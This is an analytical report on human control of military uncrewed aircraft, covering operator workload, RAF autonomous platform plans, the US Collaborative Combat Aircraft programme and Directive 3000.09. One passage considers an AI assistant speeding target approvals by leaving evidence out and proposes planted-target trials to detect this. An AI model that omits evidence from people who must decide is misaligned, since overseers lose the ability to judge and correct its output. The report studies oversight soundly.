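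The arithmetic is different for attacks. Suppose 80 aircraft each find a vehicle that might be a launcher, and someone needs five minutes to examine each one. One person would need six hours and forty minutes. Finishing in ten minutes would take 40 people, or one person spending only seven and a half seconds on each vehicle. Better software for moving the swarm would make this worse, because the aircraft would find more possible targets in less time.

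The number of separate judgements matters more than the number of aircraft. If 80 aircraft attack one warship far from other traffic, a commander may be able to examine the target once and approve the whole attack. If they attack 80 lorries scattered among villages, each lorry has different people around it, so a single approval covering all of them could only set limits in advance.

### Cropsey's warning and AI assistants

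The software in most of these experiments was simple by the standards of 2026. Aircraft can now revise their own routes, which would remove many of the interruptions that kept Cummings and Mitchell's participants busy. Their figures therefore probably understate how many aircraft one person could keep moving today. An AI assistant could also summarise what an aircraft has been doing, which should help with the problem that Olsen and Goodrich thought limited fan-out most.

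But connecting more aircraft also brings in more data. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the US Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that operators already faced an overwhelming mental load. Speaking of future crewed and uncrewed aircraft, he said, "I think we risk drowning people in the data" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The uncrewed aircraft are fighters that pilots will direct from the cockpits of crewed ones. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight uncrewed aircraft per crewed fighter.

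A fighter pilot has less attention to spare for supervising other aircraft than most of the participants in these experiments had, because the pilot also has to fly. The Dstl and QinetiQ trials suggest that in a dangerous moment the pilot will ignore the other aircraft. A pilot could still order three of them to search ahead, but would find it much harder to assess a target for one of them while avoiding a missile.

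Cropsey compared a good control system to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but easy to use, and said that decisions about where to point and what to shoot should be largely intuitive. This is good advice for moving aircraft, but applying it to decisions to fire risks creating the illusion of a human decision that the Ministry of Defence warned about in 2018. For example, a screen with one highlighted target and one button would be very intuitive, but it could leave the operator with little to decide.

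An assistant can shorten a decision by leaving evidence out or by gathering it faster, for example by finding earlier video of the same vehicle and pointing out the house next door. Both would reduce interaction time and raise the calculated fan-out, so testers could not distinguish between them by measuring only speed and workload. They could do so by running a trial with planted wrong targets, with and without the assistant.

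Assistants that set the order in which the operator sees requests need similar care. Sycara and Lewis describe experiments with simulated rescue robots in which people generally did worse when the screen showed only one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when they could see the whole queue. Putting the quickest repairs first worked well. The same rule would be dangerous for approving targets, because easy approvals would come first and doubtful cases, such as a vehicle near a school, would wait until the operator was tired and short of time.

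### Staffing a ground team

These results are evidence against setting a single ratio of aircraft to operators. One person can supervise the flying of many aircraft, but the number of people who judge targets has to depend on how many decisions may come up at once and how long each one takes.

If a force has 12 aircraft, and each again works for two hours before it needs a ten-minute decision on a target, the decisions alone would keep one person busy more than 90% of the time, well above the level at which performance suffers. Two people would each be busy a little under half the time. A third would let the team handle three targets at once, though this may look wasteful on quiet days. Another person could supervise the flights, since 12 aircraft is within the limit that Porat and colleagues found for health monitoring.

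This comes to four people, whereas 12 Reapers would need 36 in their cabins. The savings come mainly from needing fewer people to fly the aircraft. Each person who judges targets would still need support from imagery analysts and a lawyer, and a shift lasting many hours would need replacements. If the aircraft search more ground and find more targets than Reapers do, more people may be needed to judge those targets.

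Adding people works best if each has a clear area of responsibility. Porat and colleagues found that teams usually did better than one operator with the same number of aircraft. One person did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team had to spend time coordinating. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) tested pairs of people with 24 simulated rescue robots. Pairs who took 12 robots each searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims. Earlier participants had been at or over their limits with 12 robots each, so two people with 24 had no spare capacity.

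Dividing the work by area also helps with target decisions. The person who has watched an area should usually decide on requests from it, while a colleague takes over their other aircraft. Handing each request to the next available person would use staff efficiently, but that person would lack what the first had learned about the area. If requests still outnumber the people able to examine them, the remaining aircraft have to hold their fire, even if some targets escape.

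## The Royal Air Force's plans for autonomous aircraft since 2024

The RAF wants uncrewed aircraft that fly with its fighters and carry out tasks by themselves, while people direct them from a cockpit or the ground. It calls them autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs). By late 2026 the only one it had announced as in service was StormShroud, a small aircraft that jams radars and carries no weapons. The government had also budgeted £300 million to begin developing an armed jet. Its published plans list several missions for the jet but do not make clear who would authorise it to fire.

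### Beyond Reaper and Protector

When the Royal Air Force published its ACP strategy in 2024, its remotely piloted aircraft had flown more than 145,000 hours on operations. Protector would continue their surveillance and attack work, but the RAF judged such aircraft "more vulnerable" in a war against an opponent of similar strength. A Reaper could circle slowly for hours over Afghanistan because nobody there could easily shoot it down. It also needed a radio link to its pilot, and an opponent with modern missiles and jammers could attack the aircraft, the link or both.

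The RAF described a paradox in which the equipment it keeps adding to help its best aircraft survive makes each one more expensive and slower to buy, and leaves commanders less willing to risk it. Autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) were meant to avoid this problem by costing about a tenth as much as crewed aircraft. The strategy sorts them into three tiers according to how acceptable it would be to lose them.

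| Tier | What the RAF expects | Target set in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable | The aircraft flies one mission, or very few | In operation by the end of 2024 |
| Attritable | The aircraft should come back, but the RAF can accept losing it | A critical part of the combat force by 2030 |
| Survivable | The aircraft must come back, because losing it would change how the RAF fights | No date of its own |

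By 2035 the RAF also wanted its ACPs to work smoothly with Britain's next crewed fighter.

The tiers rank aircraft by value, so they are a poor guide to how much an aircraft decides for itself or whether it carries a weapon. A disposable aircraft could be a decoy or a flying bomb. But being willing to lose an aircraft can affect a decision to attack. An operator who is unsure whether a vehicle is a missile launcher could send an attritable aircraft low over it for a better look, a flight no commander would order a pilot to make. Commanders might also approve missions they would have thought too dangerous for a crew, which would leave people with more attacks to judge.

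### Objectives that change people's jobs

The RAF wants ACPs to carry out their tasks "without continuous human control". An aircraft could meet this objective by flying alone for an hour and then requesting permission to attack, or by having no contact with anyone between take-off and landing. The objective therefore means that nobody will steer the aircraft, but the human role in firing depends on the ministry's general policy on weapons.

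The same objective includes "reconstitution of capabilities within their network", meaning that a group of aircraft should reorganise itself after losses. If the aircraft with the best camera is shot down, another takes over the search. This is useful for surveillance but creates a problem for attacks. If an enemy missile destroys an aircraft after an operator has studied its pictures and approved its attack, a second aircraft could take over with a different weapon, arriving ten minutes later from another direction. The operator's judgement about the risk to a nearby house may no longer hold. Designers would have to decide whether the approval passes to the second aircraft or lapses when the first is destroyed, and the strategy contains no rule on this.

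Another objective is onboard automatic target recognition, in which the aircraft's software would compare what its sensors detect with what it has learned about, for example, a type of radar, and label any match. This would avoid sending hours of video over the link but, as on Taranis, a person would be told only about the objects the software selected. The RAF set no standard for how often the software may be wrong or how much of the original picture the operator must be able to see.

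The RAF expects remote mission operators to command "an increasing number" of aircraft as autonomy improves. It did not propose a ratio of operators to aircraft, which is sensible because the number depends so much on the task. Part of the motive is staffing, since one problem the RAF wanted ACPs to solve was its limited capacity to train crews for a large increase in flights before and during a war. Its workforce model is a small permanent core that reservists would rapidly enlarge in a crisis.

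The RAF warned that the safety certification of some ACPs might be too limited for training flights, in which case all training would take place in simulators. Some operators might then go to war without ever having directed a real aircraft. This may matter less than it sounds for learning to judge targets, because a simulator can present an operator with hundreds of doubtful cases, including school buses and decoys, and record each mistake. But it can only include the kinds of confusion its designers thought of, whereas Reaper crews learned to recognise a farmer digging a ditch by watching real farmers for long hours.

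### Questions the RAF left open

Much remained undecided when the strategy was published. Air Vice-Marshal Lincoln Taylor, then in charge of the RAF's future equipment, wrote in its foreword that the RAF and the Royal Navy would seek to resolve "outstanding questions". The questions he listed were how commanders would use the aircraft, "how to resolve debate on ethical and legal employment", and where money would bring the most benefit. The amount of funding was also undecided.

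Leaving the ethical debate open in 2024 was defensible for a jammer but is harder to defend for an armed aircraft, because the outcome affects the design. If a person must approve every shot, the aircraft needs a suitable communications link and enough fuel to wait for a decision. Engineers who learn of this requirement after fixing the aircraft's size may be unable to meet it.

The RAF also said that, to move faster in what it calls high-risk operations, it might have to "modify, adjust, or dispense with" some of the regulation that normally applies when it acquires equipment. It was mainly arguing for accepting the loss of cheap aircraft. However, a crash mostly endangers the aircraft and whatever is beneath it, while a fault in target recognition endangers people wherever the aircraft searches. A commander can reasonably accept a weaker airframe in wartime without also accepting less testing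 of the software that identifies targets.

### A crewed jet takes control of a drone

In 2024 QinetiQ tested whether the crew of a jet in flight could direct an autonomous jet drone. UK Defence Journal's *UK first as crewed aircraft controls autonomous jet drone* reported the trial as a national first. The aim was to test control rather than weapons. Mackenzie's *Jet Aircraft Pairs with UAV in UK’s First Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Demonstration* reported that Commodore Steve Bolton, who was responsible for future naval aviation programmes, connected the trial with the Royal Navy's wish for more combat aircraft at sea.

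QinetiQ and BAE Systems moved on to the Typhoon, the RAF's main fighter, in 2025. In their joint Project Hera, they tested controlling uncrewed aircraft from a simulated Typhoon, with real flights to follow. Janes reported that the tests covered the pilot's controls, the connections between the aircraft, and "goal-based autonomy", in which the pilot sets a goal and the uncrewed aircraft works out how to reach it.

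The companies simulated existing military data links, including Link 16, a secure radio network that NATO aircraft use to share positions and short messages. Using a link that Typhoons already have makes the idea much easier to introduce. But Link 16 is far better at carrying map symbols than live video. A pilot could use it to send an autonomous aircraft to search an area, or to assign it an enemy fighter that both aircraft can track on radar. It would be poorly suited to sending the video a pilot would need to judge whether a lorry beside a farmhouse is a missile launcher.

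### StormShroud

StormShroud is designed to jam enemy radars so that Typhoons and F-35s can get past them. According to the Royal Air Force's *StormShroud Takes Flight*, the aircraft entered operational service in May 2025 and made its first in-service flight that June, over a weapons range in Cumbria. It has a wingspan of 3.5 metres. A team on the ground launches it from a catapult, and it lands by parachute onto an airbag.

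The people in charge of StormShroud are also on the ground. 216 Squadron operates the aircraft with help from the RAF Regiment, the service's own infantry. The squadron has a core of full-time aircrew, engineers and RAF Regiment personnel, plus many reservists, some of whom work in the drone industry. In December 2025 the squadron flew several of the aircraft together over Salisbury Plain.

StormShroud cruises at 46 knots (about 85 kilometres an hour), too slow to accompany a fighter. It needs two hours to cover the distance a jet flying at 460 knots covers in 12 minutes. The ground team therefore has to launch it long before the fighters arrive and have it in the right place when they do. The teamwork is largely planning and timing, and the fighter pilot need not control StormShroud.

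A person decides when and where to jam. A mistake could expose the fighters or interfere with friendly radios, but it wouldn't directly kill anyone, so a jammer is a sensible place to start. It also lets the RAF learn about links under realistic conditions, which matters because an armed aircraft that has to wait for permission would depend on them. Defense Aerospace's *RAF Expands Loyal Wingman Program with New UK ACP Tranche 2 Requirements* (2025) describes 216 Squadron gathering data on how well the aircraft's own links hold up once it starts jamming.

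StormShroud is weaker evidence of progress in autonomy. In its 2026 account, the RAF wrote that work had begun on the advanced autonomy that would make such aircraft "truly game-changing". The first autonomous collaborative platform (ACP) therefore entered service before the RAF had developed much of the autonomy its name implies.

StormShroud's date of entry into service is unclear. In June 2026, over a year after the date the RAF gave, the UK government promised in *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* to bring it into service "this year". The RAF described the period after the first flight as one of "intensive development and testing", so the two dates may refer to different milestones. If StormShroud was the aircraft meant to meet the 2024 target for disposable ACPs, it was about five months late by the RAF's date and well over a year late by the government's.

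### Storm Fire and the line between aircraft and missile

Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, the head of the RAF, announced two more uncrewed aircraft in July 2026. Storm Chrome would be another electronic attack aircraft. Storm Fire would fly up to 1,000 miles and destroy itself when it hit its target, according to Breaking Defense's *Storm Fighter* (2026). The RAF intends to mass-produce Storm Fire in many factories, according to Aviation Week's *Low-Cost RAF Attack Drone Made For Mass Production In Conflict*.

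Storm Fire is itself the weapon, so it has no separate weapon to release. The announcement covered its range and purpose, but not who would launch it, from where, or whether anyone could redirect it in flight. The RAF's existing categories don't settle these questions either, because they leave unclear whether Storm Fire is an uncrewed system or a missile. It fits the definition of a disposable ACP, but like a cruise missile it flies a long way without a crew and explodes, and the 2024 strategy excludes cruise missiles from uncrewed systems. The ministry's 2026 investment plan mentions "one-way effectors" under munitions.

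The category affects what people expect of the person in charge. For a cruise missile, the main human decision usually comes before launch, when a commander examines a particular target and orders the attack. A mission operator supervises an aircraft in flight and can change its task. At 100 knots, an aircraft would take almost nine hours to cover 1,000 miles. If its target is an ammunition depot, the commander's decision before launch may well still be sound when the aircraft arrives. If the target is a mobile radar, it may have moved, and a person or a machine has to find it again.

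Two versions of Storm Fire could look the same from outside but give people very different roles. One would fly to coordinates that a person had checked. The other would search an area at the end of its flight and dive on whatever its recognition software picked out, so it would select its own target within preset limits. The 2022 policy would allow the second version only if those limits suited the context.

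Requiring approval for Storm Fire's final dive would put some pressure on the operator to find a target worth hitting. A reusable aircraft can return if the operator turns down an attack, but Storm Fire may be lost for nothing unless it has the fuel and a link to go somewhere else. A low price would ease that pressure by making the loss easier to accept.

### From the Strategic Defence Review to Tranche 2

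In June 2025, the Strategic Defence Review, a study of the armed forces by independent reviewers, gave political support to plans for a larger, armed aircraft. The reviewers wrote that "the primacy of crewed aircraft is being fundamentally challenged", FlightGlobal reported. They recommended moving from an entirely crewed combat force to a mix of crewed, uncrewed and increasingly autonomous aircraft. The autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) were to work with current and future fighters and be able to fly from Britain's aircraft carriers.

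The reviewers were more cautious about funding. They recommended that investment in ACPs "should be considered" alongside investment in the next crewed fighter, but this was not a commitment to buy either.

On 29 July 2025, the Ministry of Defence issued a notice to industry for "Tranche 2" of the ACP programme. Jennings, in *UK launches ACP Tranche 2 'loyal wingman' effort*, writes that it asked companies about electronic warfare, stealthy aircraft, one-way attack aircraft and autonomy. Defense Aerospace puts the planned value at £20 million before tax, with an invitation to bid around April 2026 and contracts to run from April 2027 to April 2029. The notice was a request for information with a provisional timetable, not an order. The sum would pay for prototypes and trials but not a fleet.

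The ministry also wanted autonomy that would reduce hands-on control while aircraft carried out complex missions "under human supervision", according to Defense Aerospace's summary of the notice. An aircraft could meet that condition whether it needs a person's approval for each attack or attacks unless a person vetoes it.

### What the Defence Investment Plan pays for

The UK Ministry of Defence budgeted for an uncrewed fighter in *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the government launched on 30 June 2026 and which covers the four financial years to March 2030. By the launch, the ministry had adopted the American term for such aircraft, collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). Luke Pollard, the Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry, named the British programme Storm Fighter in a keynote speech that July.

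| Item | Budget to March 2030 | What the government had committed to by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed fighters (Storm Fighter) | £300 million | Starting a development programme |
| Next crewed fighter | £8.6 billion | A £4.6 billion contract for design and testing |
| Typhoon | £5.4 billion | Keeping and upgrading a fleet already in service |
| Protector | £590 million | Reaper's remotely piloted successor |
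| Storm Fire and Storm Chrome | No separate figure in the air budget | Plans to develop them |
| Uncrewed aircraft for every combat squadron | None yet | An aim for 2030 to 2035 |

Uncrewed fighters get a little over 1% of the spending that the plan itemises for the air force, about half as much as Protector. The ministry nevertheless says that CCAs will carry extra missiles, extend the reach of sensors and fly far ahead of crewed aircraft. It plans to spend at least £70 billion on new air equipment between 2030 and 2035, but it has left spending in those years unallocated so that it can respond to new threats and technology. It has also promised not to start work on new equipment until it can show that the equipment is affordable. Supplying the aircraft to every squadron is therefore an ambition that depends on later decisions.

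TWZ's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK’s Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) estimates that one British CCA might cost $28.5 million, based on a reported price of a quarter of a Typhoon. At that price, the whole £300 million budget would buy about 14 aircraft, with nothing left for development. A quarter of a Typhoon is also well above the tenth of a crewed aircraft's cost that the RAF had in mind in 2024.

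Britain has already abandoned one such project, Project Mosquito, without fully explaining why. It was meant to fly an uncrewed fighter by 2023. The ministry gave the contract to Spirit AeroSystems, an American-owned company, in 2021 and cancelled it the following year. Newdick (2026), in *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program*, suspects that the budget of about $41 million over three years was too small. Storm Fighter has roughly ten times as much, but when the government named it, it had no confirmed design, builder or timetable for buying aircraft. An RAF official told the same conference that if a company offered an aircraft costing three-quarters as much as an F-35, the service should "rip up" the programme and start again.

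The planned dates have moved both earlier and later. In 2024 the RAF wanted attritable aircraft to be a critical part of its combat force by 2030. Under the 2026 plan, the ministry aims only to have a demonstrator flying "by at least 2030". Smyth wants a demonstrator to fly with a Typhoon in 2027, and a senior RAF official quoted in *Farnborough 2026* (Jennings, 2026) confirmed that this was the service's goal. Jennings adds that an operational aircraft would follow around the turn of the decade. Even if the RAF achieves that, a few new aircraft would hardly be a critical part of its combat force.

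The Army has made a firmer promise about armed aircraft. The government's June announcement included up to 24 autonomous armed drones that would fly alongside Apache helicopters and be operational by 2030.

### Brontanax and its two possible commanders

The aircraft due to fly in 2027 is Brontanax, a stealthy jet about the size of a Hawk trainer. BAE revealed it in July 2026 at the Farnborough air show, where Wes Streeting, the new defence secretary, praised it. BAE says it built the prototype with its own research money, but the RAF official told Jennings that government funding for CCAs had made it possible. Public money may be paying for the flights, but the accounts don't say how the costs are split between BAE and the government. Brontanax has not won the Storm Fighter contract, for which American companies are likely to compete.

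TWZ cites BAE officials as saying that Brontanax's internal bay can hold any weapon the RAF now uses. Its intended jobs include attacking targets in the air and on the ground. BAE Systems' *Brontanax* page states that "a Typhoon pilot or mission commander" can operate it remotely, and the company has said that the mission commander would be on the ground. It has not disclosed how much the aircraft will do on its own. In its 2016 simulation of a successor to Taranis, BAE also left open whether a pilot or someone on the ground would be in command.

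Who should approve a shot probably depends on the target. In one of BAE's concepts, uncrewed aircraft carry long-range Meteor missiles so that a group of Typhoons can attack enemy aircraft from further away. The Typhoon pilot is well placed to approve those shots, because pilots already train to judge radar contacts and the main risk to civilians is mistaking an airliner for an enemy. The pilot may also be close enough to use a short, direct radio link when jamming has cut the link to the ground. For an attack on a vehicle in a village, a commander on the ground is a better choice, because they can consult analysts and lawyers and don't have to avoid missiles while deciding.

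An aircraft with two possible commanders also needs a rule for passing authority between them. If a ground commander refuses an attack and the link then fails, the Typhoon pilot should not be able to approve the attack without knowing about the refusal. Jennings's *BAE Systems concepting Eurofighter control of CCAs for LTE* describes work at BAE's Typhoon laboratory in Lancashire on how pilots might control such aircraft. The laboratory would be a good place to test this handover before flight trials.

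Britain may end up using foreign aircraft for some of these jobs. The Royal Navy plans to demonstrate the American YFQ-48A from one of its carriers in 2027 (D'Urso, 2026, *Royal Navy to Fly Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A from Aircraft Carrier in 2027*). British commanders would need to be sure that an imported aircraft's software enforces British rules on firing, and be able to change the settings if those rules change. The RAF's 2024 strategy already called for the ministry to own the core intellectual property in its ACPs by default. The strategy presented this as a commercial matter, but access to the software would also let British testers check that an aircraft waits for permission.

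### Why the next fighter still has a pilot

Britain is developing its next fighter, Tempest, with Japan and Italy under the Global Combat Air Programme. The £4.6 billion contract for design and testing went to Edgewing, a joint company in which BAE is a partner. The uncrewed aircraft are meant to protect Tempest and attack targets for it, and the government still considers the pilot essential. Pollard told the July conference that replacing crewed aircraft completely, as some people wanted, would be the wrong lesson to take from Ukraine. He argued that Britain has no land border with Russia, and that its global interests and NATO role require air power that "only combat jets and deep strike can deliver".

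That is a good argument for long-range fast jets, but it doesn't show that they need a person on board. Taranis was an uncrewed jet, and uncrewed aircraft don't have to be small or short-ranged.

The stronger argument for a pilot is that links to a distant headquarters are likely to fail in the heavily defended airspace the ministry wants to be able to enter. A pilot inside that airspace can still see what is happening, talk to nearby uncrewed aircraft and approve or refuse an attack. Without a pilot there, a commander would have to decide before take-off what the uncrewed aircraft should do if the link fails. However, a crewed fighter is a very expensive way to keep a person in contact with them, and it works only if the pilot has attention to spare.

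The argument may also weaken over the decades Tempest is supposed to serve, because both the links and the software will improve. A government that wants people to approve attacks may eventually find it cheaper to put the decision-maker in a large aircraft further back, with a crew who don't have to evade missiles.

### Drone Wars UK's objections

Drone Wars UK criticised the investment plan in September 2026, mainly for its cost. Its director, Chris Cole, called the increases for the armed forces "eye-watering" and contrasted them with cuts to other budgets. He singled out £5 billion for drones and more than £5 billion for military AI. In the plan, the ministry justifies the spending by arguing that Russia is becoming more aggressive and that wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have shown how much armed forces now depend on such systems. NATO has warned that Russia could be ready to use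 force against the alliance by 2030.

The campaign had already objected in its 2018 report that Britain was developing the parts of an autonomous weapon while denying any intention to build one. The RAF's strategy gives it better evidence for this than it had then, because automatic target recognition and operation without continuous control are now official objectives. Brontanax could combine both with a weapons bay.

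The ministry's 2018 reply is still accurate, but it ruled out only weapons with no human input at all. StormShroud is unarmed, and the plans do not commit the RAF to letting an aircraft fire without permission, but neither they nor the 2022 policy rules this out. When the government announced the Storm Fighter programme, it had not yet published formal requirements for the aircraft. It could use them to state which attacks need a person's approval, whether that person may be a pilot in flight, and what the aircraft must do if nobody answers.

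## The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force has ordered two types of uncrewed jet fighter that fly themselves and take instructions from people. They are the first aircraft in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. In October 2026 a fighter pilot directed one of them from the cockpit for the first time. The Air Force has promised that people will decide on every weapon release, but it is still working out who should direct the aircraft and how to train them.

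### Two aircraft with interchangeable software

General Atomics, which also makes the Reaper, builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. The "Y" marks a prototype, so the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44. The Air Force Test Center announced the YFQ-42A's first flight tests in August 2025, and the aircraft has since launched a missile from its weapons bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The Air Force expects both types to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick. Pilots of the F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, will direct the aircraft first, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47.

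The Air Force divides the aircraft's software into flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which does what a pilot would otherwise do in combat, such as choosing tactics. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, explained the split in February 2026 to a panel of the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), which published the transcript as *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Collins Aerospace supplied mission autonomy for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplied it for the YFQ-44A.

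Both programs follow technical standards that the government controls, so the Air Force can replace one with the other. Helfrich said an aircraft had just flown with Shield AI's program and switched to a second one without landing. Swapping programs lets engineers change an aircraft's tactics without touching the software that stops it from crashing, and lets the Air Force drop a supplier whose program performs badly.

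It also makes the director's job harder in one way. Brigadier General David Epperson told the panel that pilots would see the same screens whichever program an aircraft carried. But Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit develops tactics for the aircraft, said that the programs and aircraft are not equal. Two aircraft might therefore respond differently to the same button. One might turn away from an unexpected radar at once, while the other reports it and flies on. A pilot would need to learn how each program behaves, much as a flight leader learns each wingman's habits.

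Frequent updates could cause the same trouble. Jensen's "dream", which he admitted might be some way off, is to send the supplier his complaints about the software after a flight and fly a corrected version the next morning. Such updates would fix faults quickly, but pilots learn to trust a program by watching it do the right thing many times, and much of that experience might not apply to the new version.

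### One order from the cockpit to the aircraft

In Jensen's outline of the chain of control, a person in a crewed aircraft uses a tablet that communicates with the mission autonomy over a data link, and information comes back the same way. As a hypothetical example, an F-22 pilot could use the tablet to send a YFQ-44A on patrol.

The pilot selects the aircraft on the tablet, draws a patrol area on the map, and sets a height and an end time. They can change or delete any of this before pressing "send". The link carries the order as a short message, and the mission autonomy replies with the task it has received and what it is doing. If the reply shows the wrong area, the pilot can correct or cancel the order. If no reply arrives, the pilot can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost, and has to assume that the aircraft may already be carrying out the order.

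The mission autonomy converts an order such as "patrol here" into headings, speeds and turns, and sets where the sensors point. It passes the manoeuvres to the flight autonomy, which moves the control surfaces and the throttle. The pilot doesn't approve each turn and has no stick to fly the other aircraft. As long as the link works, they can still move the patrol area, give the aircraft a new task or send it home.

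If the aircraft detects a possible enemy, it reports the contact. The pilot must then decide whether to attack, because the order to patrol doesn't include permission to fire. Once the pilot approves an attack, the software can position the aircraft and prepare the missile. The pilot can cancel the attack until launch, but only if the message reaches the aircraft in time.

A reply that repeats the order shows only that the aircraft received it. The software might accept "stay south of the river" and then use a map with the river in the wrong place. Showing the pilot the planned route before the aircraft flies it would expose some of these errors, but it would also give the pilot one more thing to look at.

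### What the flight tests have shown about control

The first tests used an older General Atomics jet drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, as a stand-in. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct one through a mock mission over Nevada. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reported that General Atomics paid for the test. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the US government owned the communications technology, so no single company would control it.

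Early in 2026 an F-22 pilot again directed an MQ-20, this time with newer software. The pilot changed its waypoints, put it on patrol and had it engage a simulated threat, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). Helfrich said a recent F-22 demonstration with a stand-in aircraft had used the exact equipment the Air Force would field. These flights were therefore good evidence that the controls and link worked, but weaker evidence of how the new aircraft would respond.

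That spring, the Experimental Operations Unit, which Jensen commands, flew a series of missions with the YFQ-44A in California, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026). Its members worked with test crews and Anduril's technicians to refine the procedures for deploying the aircraft and keeping them flying. The Air Force's account does not identify who gave the aircraft their orders in flight, or how. The exercise shows that the future users can run the aircraft from an airfield, which matters a lot in a war, but not how well they can direct a fight from there.

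A test in June used a tablet made by the software company Autonodyne to connect an F-35 to an MQ-20 beyond line of sight (Singsit, 2026, *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*). Such a link would let a director stay far from the aircraft, but it needs a relay between them.

In the summer both new types flew beside crewed fighters. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, described the YFQ-44A's flights as a step towards true teaming. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, makes clear that the fighter pilots did not control the uncrewed aircraft on these flights. A photograph of the aircraft in formation shows that they can share airspace, which matters to everyone near them, but it doesn't show that the fighter pilot can give the uncrewed aircraft orders.

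That evidence came in early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A. The pilot issued "high-level tactical directives", according to the Air Force description D'Urso quotes, and the aircraft's software carried them out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This was the first flight in which a fighter pilot commanded one of the aircraft the Air Force is buying. The description leaves out how much attention this took, how often the pilot had to repeat or correct an order, and whether the pilot was also dealing with an opponent. All of these would matter more if the pilot were directing three or four aircraft.

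*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's software flew several of the aircraft in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. If the aircraft can coordinate their own movements, a director can give one order to the group, but it will then be harder to see what each aircraft is about to do.

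In early December 2026 the Air Force sent two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As to Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. They flew about 1,785 miles directly from Creech in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the Experimental Operations Unit, had said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain of control, as part of an attack with crewed fighters. He expected the demonstration to be small, and wanted to learn, among other things, whether the button he pushes to say "target" works properly.

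Emerald Flag is a better test than the October flight of whether orders get through when many aircraft are using the network. A similar uncrewed fighter, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, had already flown with an F-15EX fighter at the Valiant Shield exercise in the Pacific, with Jensen's unit taking part (D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). Boeing first developed the MQ-28 for Australia, and it is not part of the American programme.

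### Directive 3000.09 and the choice of target

In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promised that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and reserved every decision to release one for a human operator. The Pentagon's general rules allow more autonomy than this. The department set them out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

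The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the software selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and prioritise possible targets and choose when to fire. If the software selects the target, the weapon meets the American definition of an autonomous one discussed earlier, even if a human supervisor "on the loop" can stop it.

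Three orders that an F-22 pilot might give show where the boundary lies.

| Order | Who selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack this aircraft" | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| "Attack this group of four aircraft" | The pilot selects the group, and the software may choose the sequence and timing | Semi-autonomous |
| "Attack any enemy aircraft that enters this area in the next 20 minutes" | The software | Autonomous, even if the pilot can veto each shot |

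The directive gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example of a specific target group, so a pilot who orders an attack on a group could approve four attacks with one decision. That satisfies the Air Force's promise only if a human decision to attack the group counts as a decision to release each missile. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said after a test that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Those parameters could be details of an attack that the pilot has already ordered, or conditions under which the aircraft may begin one.

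The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to all these weapons. American officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The standard is as flexible as Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", but the directive adds firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further instructions.

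The original 2012 text also covered lost links. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to be designed so that, if contact was lost, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Under this rule, jamming could stop new attacks, but an aircraft might still finish one that its operator had already ordered. British policy has no equally specific rule.

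Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before entry into service. Among other things, they check that the weapon's design allows for human judgement, that the weapon has undergone testing in realistic conditions, and that it minimises the risk of unintended attacks. Lawyers conduct a separate review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the officials' review but not the legal one.

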